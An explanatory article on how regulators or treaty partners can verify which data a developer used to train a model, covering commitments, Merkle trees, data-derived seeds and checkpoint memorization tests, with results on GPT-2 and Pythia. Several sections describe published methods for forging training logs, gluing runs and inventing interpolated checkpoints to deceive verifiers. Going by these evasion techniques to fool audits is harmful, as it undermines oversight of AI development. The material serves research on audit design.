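# Verifying that declared training data was actually used in a training run

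## What a training-data declaration says and how it can be false

Training-data verification is the task of checking which data produced an AI model when the only account comes from the developer that trained it. The developer issues a data declaration, which states what data went into training and in what order. A verifier, which might be a regulator, a customer or a rival government under a treaty, checks the declaration without assuming it is true. This is hard because a finished model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can recover a full account of the training data from that list. Most verification methods come from machine-learning security, where researchers first built them to establish who owns a model.

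### How training turns data into weights

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of numerical weights, often billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step the training software takes a batch of examples from the dataset and computes the loss, a number for how badly the model did on them. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. That works out at about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The software then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

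new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. Many large runs use a more elaborate rule, such as the Adam optimizer, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state.

A declaration has to state the order of the training examples as well as their contents. The same examples in a different order give different weights, because the software computes each gradient at the weights that the earlier batches produced.

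Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of training. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints, together with the data declared for it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on web text. Each batch held 491,520 tokens, so the run covered about 8.8 billion tokens. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps divided it into 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. Restarting such a run from the middle also requires the optimizer state, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) counts it as part of the checkpoint.

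A training transcript contains the ordered data D, the settings M and the checkpoints W₀, W₁, …, Wₘ, the last of which is the finished model. M covers whatever else is needed to repeat the run: the model design, loss function, optimizer, random seeds and perhaps hardware details. A developer who hands over a transcript makes a claim that others could, in principle, test by repeating the training.

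The law requires developers to publish far less detail. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers of general-purpose models list their large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, but they give the total quantity of text only as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. California has required summaries on 12 topics since January 2026 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The EU's AI Office can fine a provider over a defective summary, but the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether specific content went into a model. The template also doesn't require evidence that would let readers test a provider's claims, such as the statement in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5*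 (2026) that the model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries and found that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

### Why a verifier cares about the data

Suppose a rule forbids training on working cyber-exploits. A developer who wants to avoid scrutiny declares ordinary text and omits the exploits. Choi and colleagues list this case first in a table of six things a verifier might want to establish, each with the developer's motive for lying.

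A declaration can also misstate the quantity of training. If oversight begins above a certain amount, a developer just over the line has a reason to report less. A developer can also start from the weights of an existing model and claim to have trained from scratch, which leaves the older model's data and computing power out of the declaration. In other cases, a developer has a reason to overstate the training. Where a rule requires a model to receive certain safety training, a developer may skip some of it to save money, or because it would interfere with something the developer wants the model to do. The verifier then needs to know that the model was trained on at least as much data as the declaration lists.

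Two other entries in the table, backdoors and single examples, are much harder to detect. A backdoor is an improbable input that triggers forbidden behaviour, and a developer can plant one with very little data. A single example might be one copyrighted book. Choi and colleagues concede that their tools miss small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The table's goal for banned content is more modest. Given n declared examples of a permitted kind, the verifier should be able to detect whether the developer also trained on a further kn examples of a different kind, where k is a fraction the verifier cares about.

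The same question arises between governments, with higher stakes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the declaring state claims, and making sure there are no undeclared ones. Verifying a data declaration is part of the first task. It can establish how a known model was trained, but not whether the same state trained another model in a hidden data centre.

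### From proof of ownership to proof of training data

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, a way to settle disputes over who trained a model. The true owner has a transcript of the training run, which a thief who copied only the finished weights would have to forge. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from the transcript, repeats the training between them and checks whether the results roughly agree. Other researchers soon published forgeries that passed the original checks, and later schemes have relied on heuristics, without a proof of security.

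Shavit took up the idea for a different purpose, the enforcement of rules on large training runs, and built a three-part framework around it:

- Firmware on AI chips saves a copy of the weights in memory at random moments and logs a short fingerprint of that copy.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every run and, for each logged fingerprint, must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
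- Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can examine a random sample.

The fingerprints tie the transcript to computation on a physical machine. Without them, a developer could present a flawless transcript of some other, harmless run. Shavit also estimated that inspectors would need to sample about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

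The framework depends on the verifier being able to tell a true transcript from a false one. Shavit named this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript and left it unsolved. Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, then addressed a narrower version called Proof-of-Training-Data, which covers the data but not the training settings. Its formal definition has two parts.

Let D be the data that the developer really used, M the settings, J the supporting evidence (in practice the checkpoints) and Wₘ the finished weights. An honest developer should nearly always pass:

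Pr( verifier accepts D, M, J, Wₘ ) ≥ 1 − δ₁

Now let the developer use any feasible computation to concoct a false account D′, M′, J′ of the same finished weights, with D′ different from D. The liar should nearly always fail:

Pr( verifier rejects D′, M′, J′, Wₘ ) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. The probabilities are taken over hardware noise and both parties' random choices, such as which segments the verifier inspects. With δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.1, the verifier would wrongly reject at most one honest run in a hundred and accept at most one false declaration in ten.

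Read literally, the second line covers a declaration that is wrong about one example in a billion, and no practical check could meet that standard. Shavit's earlier definition allows for small errors by counting a declaration as false only if it differs from the truth by more than a set number of inserted or deleted examples (or by a set amount in the settings). Choi and colleagues make a similar allowance informally. They say that they offer a toolkit of heuristics with no proof of correctness, and that they prioritize catching lies about a substantial fraction of the data.

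A protocol has to satisfy two conditions to meet the definition. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same finished weights through honest training. A very small model shows why uniqueness matters. Fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives y = x, and so does fitting one to (2, 2) and (3, 3). A developer who used the first pair could declare the second, and a verifier who repeated the whole calculation would find nothing wrong. Large networks are more complicated, because training from different starting weights leads to many different finished weights, but there are still easy ways to cheat. The crudest is to declare that the finished weights were the random starting weights and that no training took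 place. A subtler one is to craft artificial examples whose gradients push the weights wherever the developer wants. The remedy for both is to accept only runs for which the developer fixed the data, their order and the starting weights beforehand.

Proof-of-learning has to meet a weaker standard. It only has to hold against a cheat who uses less computing power than the original training took, since a thief willing to use that much could simply train a model. A developer hiding a forbidden run may be willing to use twice as much. Unlike a thief, the developer also has the true transcript and can use it to construct a false one. Any method that meets the stricter standard would also settle ownership disputes.

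### Five kinds of false declaration

A developer might declare a training run of 18 segments that uses only news articles, except for a required set of safety dialogues at the end. That declaration could be false in any of these ways.

| Kind | What the developer did | What the developer declares |
|---|---|---|
| Data addition | Trained on all the declared data and also, during segment 10, on exploit code | The news and the dialogues only |
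| Data subtraction | Left out half of the safety dialogues | All of the dialogues |
| Substitution | Replaced some of the news in segment 10 with an equal amount of exploit code | News throughout segment 10 |
| Invented checkpoints | Calculated checkpoints 6 to 17 by formula, to lead up to a finished model with a different history | Ordinary training on news in those segments |
| Joined runs | Took checkpoints 0 to 9 from a clean run and the rest from a second run that began with exploit code | One continuous run |

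Addition is harder for the verifier to check than subtraction. Subtracted examples still appear in the declaration, so the verifier can test whether the model behaves as if it had seen them, but the verifier does not have the added examples and may not know what they are. Choi and colleagues simulated addition by adding extra data to one segment of their GPT-2 run, either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of GitHub code.

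Substitution combines addition and subtraction, and it can be more dangerous than either alone. Extra data tends to move the weights further than usual during a segment, which may reveal the addition. If the developer drops as many examples as they add, the segment has the right length again and this evidence becomes weaker.

A developer can present parts of two separate training runs as one run, which the technical literature calls gluing. The weights jump from one run's path to the other's at the join, which can expose the deception. To disguise the jump, the developer can invent checkpoints between A, the last checkpoint from the clean run, and B, the first from the other run. These checkpoints are blends of the form aB + (1 − a)A, with a rising from 0 to 1, so one large jump becomes several small steps. No training took place along those steps, even though the developer declares data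 for them.

All five are failures of faithfulness, meaning that at least one segment of the transcript would not produce the declared result if the verifier reran it.

### The covert adversary, and why the verifier does not repeat everything

How reliable the checks must be depends on who is cheating. Shavit and Choi et al. both assume a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that would benefit from breaking the rules but will do so only if it expects to keep appearing compliant. Roughly, if p is the chance of detection, G the gain from a successful lie and L the loss on exposure, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. At p = 0.9, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss, so a test that misses one lie in ten may still deter most liars.

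The verifier can also keep some tests secret, so the developer has to commit to a transcript before learning how the verifier will examine it. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency withholding some of its methods. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the verifier can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. The argument depends on L, though. A government that expects the agreement to collapse within the year has little to lose from exposure, and a 90% chance of detection might not deter it.

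Repeating the entire run would expose all five lies in the table, but a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined, as Choi and colleagues observe. The result would still not match exactly, because small hardware-level differences make two repetitions of the same training diverge. The verifier would also need the developer's data, code and weights, which are trade secrets and in some cases state secrets. The work could be done in a data centre that both sides trust, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order" even for the partial re-running of declared work.

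Verification has to be cheap as well as reliable. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% increase in the cost of training far more readily than a 20% increase. With a budget of around 1%, the verifier can repeat only a small part of the run and must rely on tests that need less computation for the rest. A declaration that is wrong about only a handful of examples will therefore almost certainly pass.

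## Fixing the dataset and its order before training begins

A developer who can revise a data declaration after training can fit it to whatever the verifier is about to check. To prevent this, the verifier can ask the developer to publish, before training starts, a short value that only one dataset will match.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file produces a hash with no visible relation to the original. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

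A commitment is a published value that fixes some information without revealing it. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), it must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the information from it, and binding, so that the developer cannot later match it to different information. A bare hash is binding, but it hides a record only from people who cannot guess it. Anyone who suspects that a dataset contains a certain news article can hash the article and look for a match. Developers can prevent this by attaching a secret random string to each record before hashing it.

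One hash of the whole dataset would commit the developer to it, but the verifier would then need the whole dataset to check a single record. A Merkle tree avoids this. For four records d₁ to d₄, with ∘ meaning "joined end to end", the developer builds it as follows:

1. Hash each record, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Hash the results in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄).
3. Hash those two together: root = H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄).

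The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that d₃ is in the dataset, the developer gives the verifier d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes d₃, hashes the result together with h₄, hashes that result together with h₁₂, and compares the final hash with the published root. To pass off a different record as d₃, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold. A dataset of 2³⁰ records, a little over a billion, needs 30 levels, so a membership proof has 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The developer stores the full tree, which takes up about 69 gigabytes. The proof also establishes the record's position in the list, because the verifier must know at each level whether the partner hash goes on the left or the right.

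Proving that something is absent is harder. Even with all one billion record hashes, a verifier could rule out only an exact copy of a particular book, because changing a single comma changes the hash.

### How a second dataset can appear to yield the same model

A Merkle root fixes the records, but the developer can still choose the starting weights and which records go into each batch. Suppose a developer commits to a clean dataset and secretly trains on other data as well. Afterwards, the developer can search the clean dataset for batches that would have moved the weights in nearly the same way, and claim to have trained on those.

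Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a model's owner could produce a training log that omits a single record the model was trained on. They were studying unlearning, the removal of someone's data from a trained model on request, and their method would let an owner ignore such a request and keep the model. The owner leaves every checkpoint in the log unchanged and replaces only the batches that contained the record. To replace a batch, the owner draws many random batches from the rest of the data, computes the weights each would have produced, and keeps the batch whose weights come closest to the actual ones.

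They tried this on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps produced weights about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded ones in straight-line distance. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

Large batches make forging easier because a training update is an average over the batch. Let σ² be the total variance of the update from one example, and b the batch size. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often a batch's update lies far from the overall mean:

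Pr( distance from the mean ≥ ε ) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

Two independent batches therefore give updates within 2ε of each other with probability at least (1 − σ²/(bε²))². For σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.81 with batches of 1,000 and 0.98 with batches of 10,000. The theorem assumes that both batches come from the same distribution, so it is less useful to a developer who wants to pass off exploit code as news articles. Thudi and colleagues did not restrict the order of the data and suggested that later work might do so.

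In 2022 Zhifeng Kong and colleagues made the search more efficient and applied it to membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer accused of using a record could produce a plausible log that omits it. Choi and colleagues note that the 2022 demonstrations used small networks.

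Rui Zhang and colleagues forged the checkpoints as well as the data in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The attacker invents a series of weights leading to the finished model, then adds small, optimized noise to ordinary data so that training on it seems to connect each checkpoint to the next. The noise makes the gradient almost zero, so training barely moves the weights, but the invented checkpoints are so close together that the gap is within the verifier's tolerance. In one version the attacker also picks supposedly random starting weights near the finished model, and the statistical checks for randomness were too loose to prevent this. Another version would have reached the finished model in a single large step. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Zhang's team only described that version, because they found it hard to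 make the optimization converge.

### Recomputing the forged steps

Every forgery described so far leaves a small error, and whether it succeeds depends on how much error the verifier accepts. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a forgery exact if the two batches give identical gradients, and approximate if the gradients differ slightly.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues argued in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that the difference is decisive. They found conditions under which no other batch from the data considered could have produced exactly the same step, and checking these conditions on a real checkpoint takes little compute. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including those that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. They also found that the small errors grow as training continues and lead to visibly different final models. In a talk on the work, Baluta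 compared such a step to a collision-resistant hash.

A verifier who insists on an exact match needs a computer that can deliver one. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that two types of GPU can produce different weights from the same data order and random seed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how large these honest errors are. For a LeNet model on MNIST, with batches of 100, the largest errors in recomputing a step were:

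| Setting | Same GPU model | Different GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic (fixed order of operations) | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

They then ran the existing forging attacks on four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. When the attacker had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point training. In bfloat16, a less precise number format common in large training runs, it was about 100 times as large. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much easier. In bfloat16 the forging error was sometimes no larger than honest error, although it varied during training. Examples the model already predicted well were the easiest to replace, because they contributed little to the gradient.

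A verifier who knows the honest error for the hardware used can therefore catch the known whole-batch forgeries. But the tolerance is hard to set. A verifier who allowed only 10⁻⁸, based on tests on their own GPU, would reject an honest developer who had used a different one, while a larger tolerance makes forgery easier.

Suliman and colleagues also asked whether exact forgeries could exist outside the original dataset. For fully connected networks (the plainest kind, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next), they proved that two different single examples never give the same gradient. Batches are another matter. If each example has d numbers, the batch has b examples and the first layer has d₁ units, then infinitely many altered batches give the same gradient whenever

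d × b > d₁ × (d + b)

For 32 MNIST images of 784 pixels each and a first layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, and they did construct such a batch. With 100 units, the right side would be 81,600 and the guarantee would no longer hold, though a forgery might still exist. The altered images may contain pixel values that no real image could have. Nobody has an efficient way to find valid ones, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that no efficient way exists.

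A verifier could also run statistical tests on the declared batches, as *The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests, because batches picked to match a gradient may not look like random draws. A simpler approach is to give the developer no control over the batches.

### Deriving the starting weights and the order from the data

Choi and colleagues do this by computing the random seed of the training run from the dataset. A seed is the number from which software generates all its "random" choices, so anyone with the same seed and software gets the same choices. For records d₁ to dₐ, the seed is:

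s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns s into the starting weights W₀. A second public generator turns s into a shuffled order for the records, and the developer sets aside the last records in that order as a validation set, which the model never trains on. The second generator can also repeat records, for runs that go through the data several times.

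The verifier repeats the calculation from the records or just from their hashes. If the result differs from the declared W₀, the verifier rejects the transcript. Checking that the developer followed the order requires a separate statistical test on the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest building s from a Merkle tree, so that the developer can reveal only the records the verifier asks for.

Changing one bit of one record changes s, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the records. A forger therefore cannot swap one batch for another undetected, because the altered dataset would have given different starting weights and a different order, and the saved checkpoints would match neither.

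The seed also stops a developer from crafting artificial examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. To craft such an example, the developer has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. Those weights depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the example, so each change to the example produces a new run with different weights. In theory, an example might still push in the desired direction from almost any weights that a run could reach, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to build one in 2023.

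The seed does not prevent data addition. A developer can follow the certified order for the declared records and slip undeclared batches in between.

### How much freedom the seed leaves

For this argument, Choi and colleagues assume that H is a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. A developer looking for a convenient seed could then only guess and check. No real hash function is a random oracle, and they leave the choice of a more realistic assumption to later work.

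A developer can still influence the order to some extent by trying different seeds until one gives a result they want. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. Suppose the developer wants certain records to fall in segment 10 of an 18-segment run that goes through the data once. Each record has a 1 in 18 chance of landing there. The chance that seven records all do is about 1 in 612 million, so roughly seven of the 4.3 billion seeds would work. For 20 records, the chance that even one seed works is below one in a thousand trillion.

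A developer can get around the 32-bit limit, because adding a space to one document also produces a new seed, and they can make as many such edits as their computers can process. But each additional record makes the search 18 times longer, so even 2⁸⁰ attempts would place only about 19 records. That is a negligible share of a large dataset, although a few records could matter to someone planting a backdoor. The verifier can stop the search by supplying a random number, after the developer has published the Merkle root, that the developer must include in the seed.

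A more ambitious cheat would look for a clean dataset and a seed that lead, through genuine training, to the weights of a model with a forbidden history. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument that this is infeasible for most neural networks. It relies on the fact that the units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Take two layers that compute M₁σ(M₂x), where M₁ and M₂ are tables of weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit. Let F be a table that renumbers the units. Then:

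M₁Fᵀ σ(F M₂ x) = M₁ σ(M₂ x)

Renumbering the units in a hidden layer moves the network's weights to different places but doesn't change its output for any input. A layer of b units can be numbered in b! ways (b × (b − 1) × … × 1), which is about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for 100 units.

Training preserves this symmetry. If someone renumbers the units in the starting weights and trains on the same data, the result is the same finished model with its units renumbered in the same way. The usual methods for drawing random starting weights make every renumbered start equally likely, so a run is just as likely to end near a renumbered version of the target model as near the target itself. If k of these versions all lie more than 2r apart, no finished model can be within r of two of them, so the chance of ending within r of the target is at most 1/k. When k is astronomically large, no one could feasibly try enough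 random seeds to get that close to the target.

The weak point is the assumption that renumbering a network's units produces many versions whose weights are far apart. Choi and colleagues give a counterexample in which every label in the training data is zero. A two-layer network can then always end with all its weights at zero, so renumbering its units changes nothing. They leave open what general condition would exclude such cases. For a particular finished model, a verifier can test the assumption by renumbering the units at random and measuring how far the weights move.

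The argument does not apply to linear models, which have a single layer and no hidden units to renumber. Their loss has only one minimum, and training reaches it from any starting weights. So in the earlier example of two pairs of points on the line y = x, certifying the starting weights and data order cannot show which pair the developer used.

The argument also fails for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because the starting weights are not random. In that case, the developer has to commit to the starting model itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes a hash of the starting weights alongside the Merkle root of the data, and the verifier can recompute the batches from a public seed.

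### Data that arrives in stages

Developers do not always have the whole dataset when training starts. Choi and colleagues extend their method to data that arrives in large instalments. When each instalment is complete, the developer hashes it into a new seed and uses that seed to shuffle it. The first seed also sets the starting weights, and training on each later instalment continues from the current weights.

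Each instalment has to be large enough that the developer cannot search for a favourable order. Twelve records have about 479 million possible orders, so a developer with 4.3 billion possible seeds could probably find one that gives the order they want. The developer also knows the current weights while assembling the next instalment, and could craft examples to suit them. If the instalment is short, the weights will not have changed much by the time the model sees those examples. The formula does not set the order of the instalments, but the developer could fix that order by including the previous seed in each new one.

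The method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during the run. The developer can commit to that data only after training starts.

### What a commitment proves, and why its date matters

A commitment proves that the developer had chosen a particular dataset by a particular time, but not that anyone trained a model on it. A developer could publish a commitment to an unobjectionable dataset, leave the files unchanged and train on something else.

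In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose publishing a single hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure, including the shuffling seed. They write that the hash on its own is only "a signed declaration of intent". To tie it to real computation, an auditor would pick random records from the committed dataset after the hash is published. The developer would then run one training step on those records, starting from the committed weights, and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This would cover only the first training step.

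The date of the commitment needs independent evidence, because a developer can type any date into a file. Without it, a developer could finish training, spend months looking for a dataset that seems to fit, and then claim that its root predates the run. A seed derived from the data offers some protection even without a trusted timestamp, since the dataset must have existed before anyone could compute the matching starting weights. But it cannot show that the developer made the commitment before learning which segments the verifier would inspect.

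The verifier can receive the root and record when it arrived, or the developer can post the root to a public ledger that the developer cannot alter. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the company doing the training posts its commitments to a blockchain before a random draw selects which parts of the run to audit. The company must also keep the underlying data, because a verifier can use a root only if someone can produce the records behind it.

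A timestamp of this kind shows only that the dataset existed by a certain date, such as 1 March. The developer could have already trained on it in January. The verifier's random number sets the earliest date the training run could have started. If the verifier issues the number on 2 March and the seed for the starting weights includes it, nobody could have computed those weights before then.

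## Testing saved checkpoints for traces of the declared data

A developer can commit to one dataset and then train on another. The saved checkpoints give the verifier some evidence of which data the developer used. A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For each checkpoint, the verifier can test whether the model has this advantage on the data declared for the preceding training segment.

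The verifier only has to compute the model's loss on a sample of examples. A 1% sample is often enough, so testing every segment takes little more than 1% of the compute used in the original training run.

### Measuring what a checkpoint remembers

Choi and colleagues define the memorization of an example d, at a checkpoint with weights W, as:

M(d, W) = mean validation loss at W − loss on d at W

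The validation examples are those the developer set aside from the shuffled dataset. A positive M means that the model predicts d better than it predicts typical unseen text. This alone is weak evidence that the model trained on d, because some text is easy to predict. For example, a page of legal boilerplate may have a high M in a model that never trained on it.

The memorization delta avoids this problem by comparing each example with itself, before and after the segment in which the developer claims to have used it:

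ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loss on a difficult article falls from 3.40 to 3.31 during segment 10, while the mean validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.28. M rises from −0.10 to −0.03, so the delta is 0.07. The loss on the article is still higher than the validation mean, but it fell by 0.07 more than the loss on unseen text.

The delta of a single example is noisy, so the verifier looks at many. They choose a small fraction p, such as 10%, and find the delta that 10% of the validation examples fall below. They then count how many declared examples fall below the same threshold. If the model trained on those examples, few should be below it, because training raises their deltas. The mean validation loss shifts every delta by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking, so for this test the verifier can rank examples by how far their loss fell.

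### Bounding the share of skipped data

Suppose the developer secretly skipped a share κ of the examples declared for a segment. Let f be the share of honestly trained examples that fall below the threshold, and v the share of validation examples that do, which is roughly p. The model never saw the skipped examples in that segment, so they should fall below the threshold about as often as validation examples. Across all the declared examples:

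share below the threshold = (1 − κ)f + κv

The first term cannot be negative, so the total is at least κv. Dividing by v gives an upper bound on κ, which Choi and colleagues call λ:

λ = (share of declared examples below the threshold) / v ≥ κ

If f is 1% and v is 10%, λ takes these values:

| Share skipped (κ) | Declared examples below the threshold | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 0.145 |
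| 50% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 9.55% | 0.955 |

With an honest segment, the verifier would find a λ of 0.10 and conclude that the developer skipped at most 10% of the data. A high λ is a reason to re-run the segment, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything. An honest segment would also give 0.55 if the model remembered its data so poorly that 5.5% of the examples fell below the threshold. A verifier who already knows f from re-running a similar segment can solve the equation for κ and get an estimate as well as an upper bound.

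The derivation assumes the developer skipped examples at random, but a dishonest developer can choose which ones to skip. Suppose half of a segment consists of near-copies of the other half, and the developer skips the copies. Training on the originals also lowers the loss on the copies. If only 2% of the copies fall below the threshold, λ is 0.15 although the developer skipped 50% of the segment, so the bound fails. The false declaration may matter less here, since the model still learned most of what the copies would have taught it.

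The derivation also assumes that the threshold would have been the same if the developer had trained on everything, though the bound holds without this assumption because the first term cannot be negative. But v is only an estimate of how often skipped examples fall below the threshold. When f is close to zero, a small error in v can make λ slightly lower than the true share, as happened in some of the experiments.

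λ can also miss a small but important part of a segment. If safety dialogues make up 1% of the segment and the developer skips half of them, λ rises only from 0.10 to 0.1045. The verifier would have to sample the dialogues separately and compare them with other dialogues that the developer held out. News articles would be a poor comparison, because a model that trains on some dialogues gets better at all of them.

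### Checking the order

The seed described in the previous section fixes the order of the examples, and the verifier needs to know whether the developer followed it. Here the possible lie is that the model trained on the examples in a different segment, so the verifier compares them with the training data as a whole instead of the validation set. For checkpoint Wᵢ, the test has three steps:

1. Sample examples from the whole training set, compute their deltas at Wᵢ and find the median.
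2. Sample n of the examples declared for segment i.
3. Count how many of these have a delta above the median.

If the declared order fits the checkpoint no better than a random order would, each example has a one in two chance of being above the median. The count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. If 65 of 100 examples are above the median:

p-value = Pr( 65 or more heads in 100 tosses ) ≈ 0.002

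An honest developer should get a low p-value. If it is high, the verifier repeats the test on a larger sample. If it is still high, the verifier re-runs the segment or rejects the transcript. The verifier can also pool the counts from all the checkpoints. With ten examples from each of 18 segments, the p-value would be below 0.0001 if 117 of the 180 examples were above the median.

A developer can get a low p-value without using all of the declared data. Suppose 80% of trained examples and 50% of skipped examples are above the median. A developer who skipped half of the segment would still have about 65% of the segment's examples above the median and would easily pass, so the verifier also needs λ.

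The test can place an example in a segment but not at a particular step within it. It works only if the developer saves at least two checkpoints per pass through the data. The developer must also commit to the data order before training. Otherwise, they could compute every example's delta at every checkpoint after training and declare each example in whichever segment it fits best.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

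Choi and colleagues tested these measures on their 18-segment run of GPT-2. On average, memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, then declined gradually. The pattern disappeared when they assigned the data to segments in a random order instead of the order used in training. In most segments, the majority of examples had deltas above the median, so a sparse sample was enough to detect the effect. The effect was weakest in the first segment.

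To simulate data subtraction, they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data and computed λ from a 1% sample, with 20 random seeds. λ was low for honest segments and consistently higher when data was missing, even if only 5% was. With half the data missing, the distribution of the deltas had two peaks, one for the trained examples and one for the skipped ones.

The sample size limits how small an omission a verifier can detect. As a rough calculation, suppose each example is 1,024 tokens long, the most GPT-2 can read at once. A segment then has 480,000 examples, and a 1% sample has 4,800. With f at 1% and v at 10%, the sampling error in λ is about 0.014, so the gap between an honest segment (0.10) and one with 5% missing (0.145) is about three times the error. With a 0.1% sample, the error would be as large as the gap. Choi and colleagues could sometimes see the overall memorization pattern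 in a sample that small, but a verifier looking for small omissions would need more data.

Choi and colleagues also used Pythia, a family of language models for which the research group EleutherAI published the checkpoints and the exact data order. They examined models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights at the beginning, middle and end of training. The memorization pattern was clearer in larger models. For honest segments, λ was usefully low at 410 million and 1 billion weights but not at 70 million. For the largest model, it was about 0.05 even with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so a developer would not have to save checkpoints very often.

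None of this detects undeclared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can show memorization of all the declared data and still have trained on more.

### Joined runs and invented checkpoints

Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs, taking the checkpoints up to the ninth from one and the rest from the other. The distance between consecutive checkpoints jumped at the join, which would lead a verifier to re-run that segment.

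The memorization measures also revealed the join. In an honest run, checkpoint 10 shows some memorization of segments 9, 8 and 7 as well as segment 10. A checkpoint from the second run shows no memorization of the first run's data, so memorization of the earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join. To see this, the verifier has to compute losses for several earlier segments but doesn't have to re-run any training.

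A developer might invent blended checkpoints to hide the jump in the weights. To test this, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and then interpolated linearly from there to a final one. They could space the invented checkpoints so that the validation loss fell as smoothly as in an honest run, and a verifier who looked only at the loss curve would not have detected them. But the invented checkpoints showed no particular memorization of the data declared for their segments, and a 1% sample was enough to reveal this. The result was the same for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with invented checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th.

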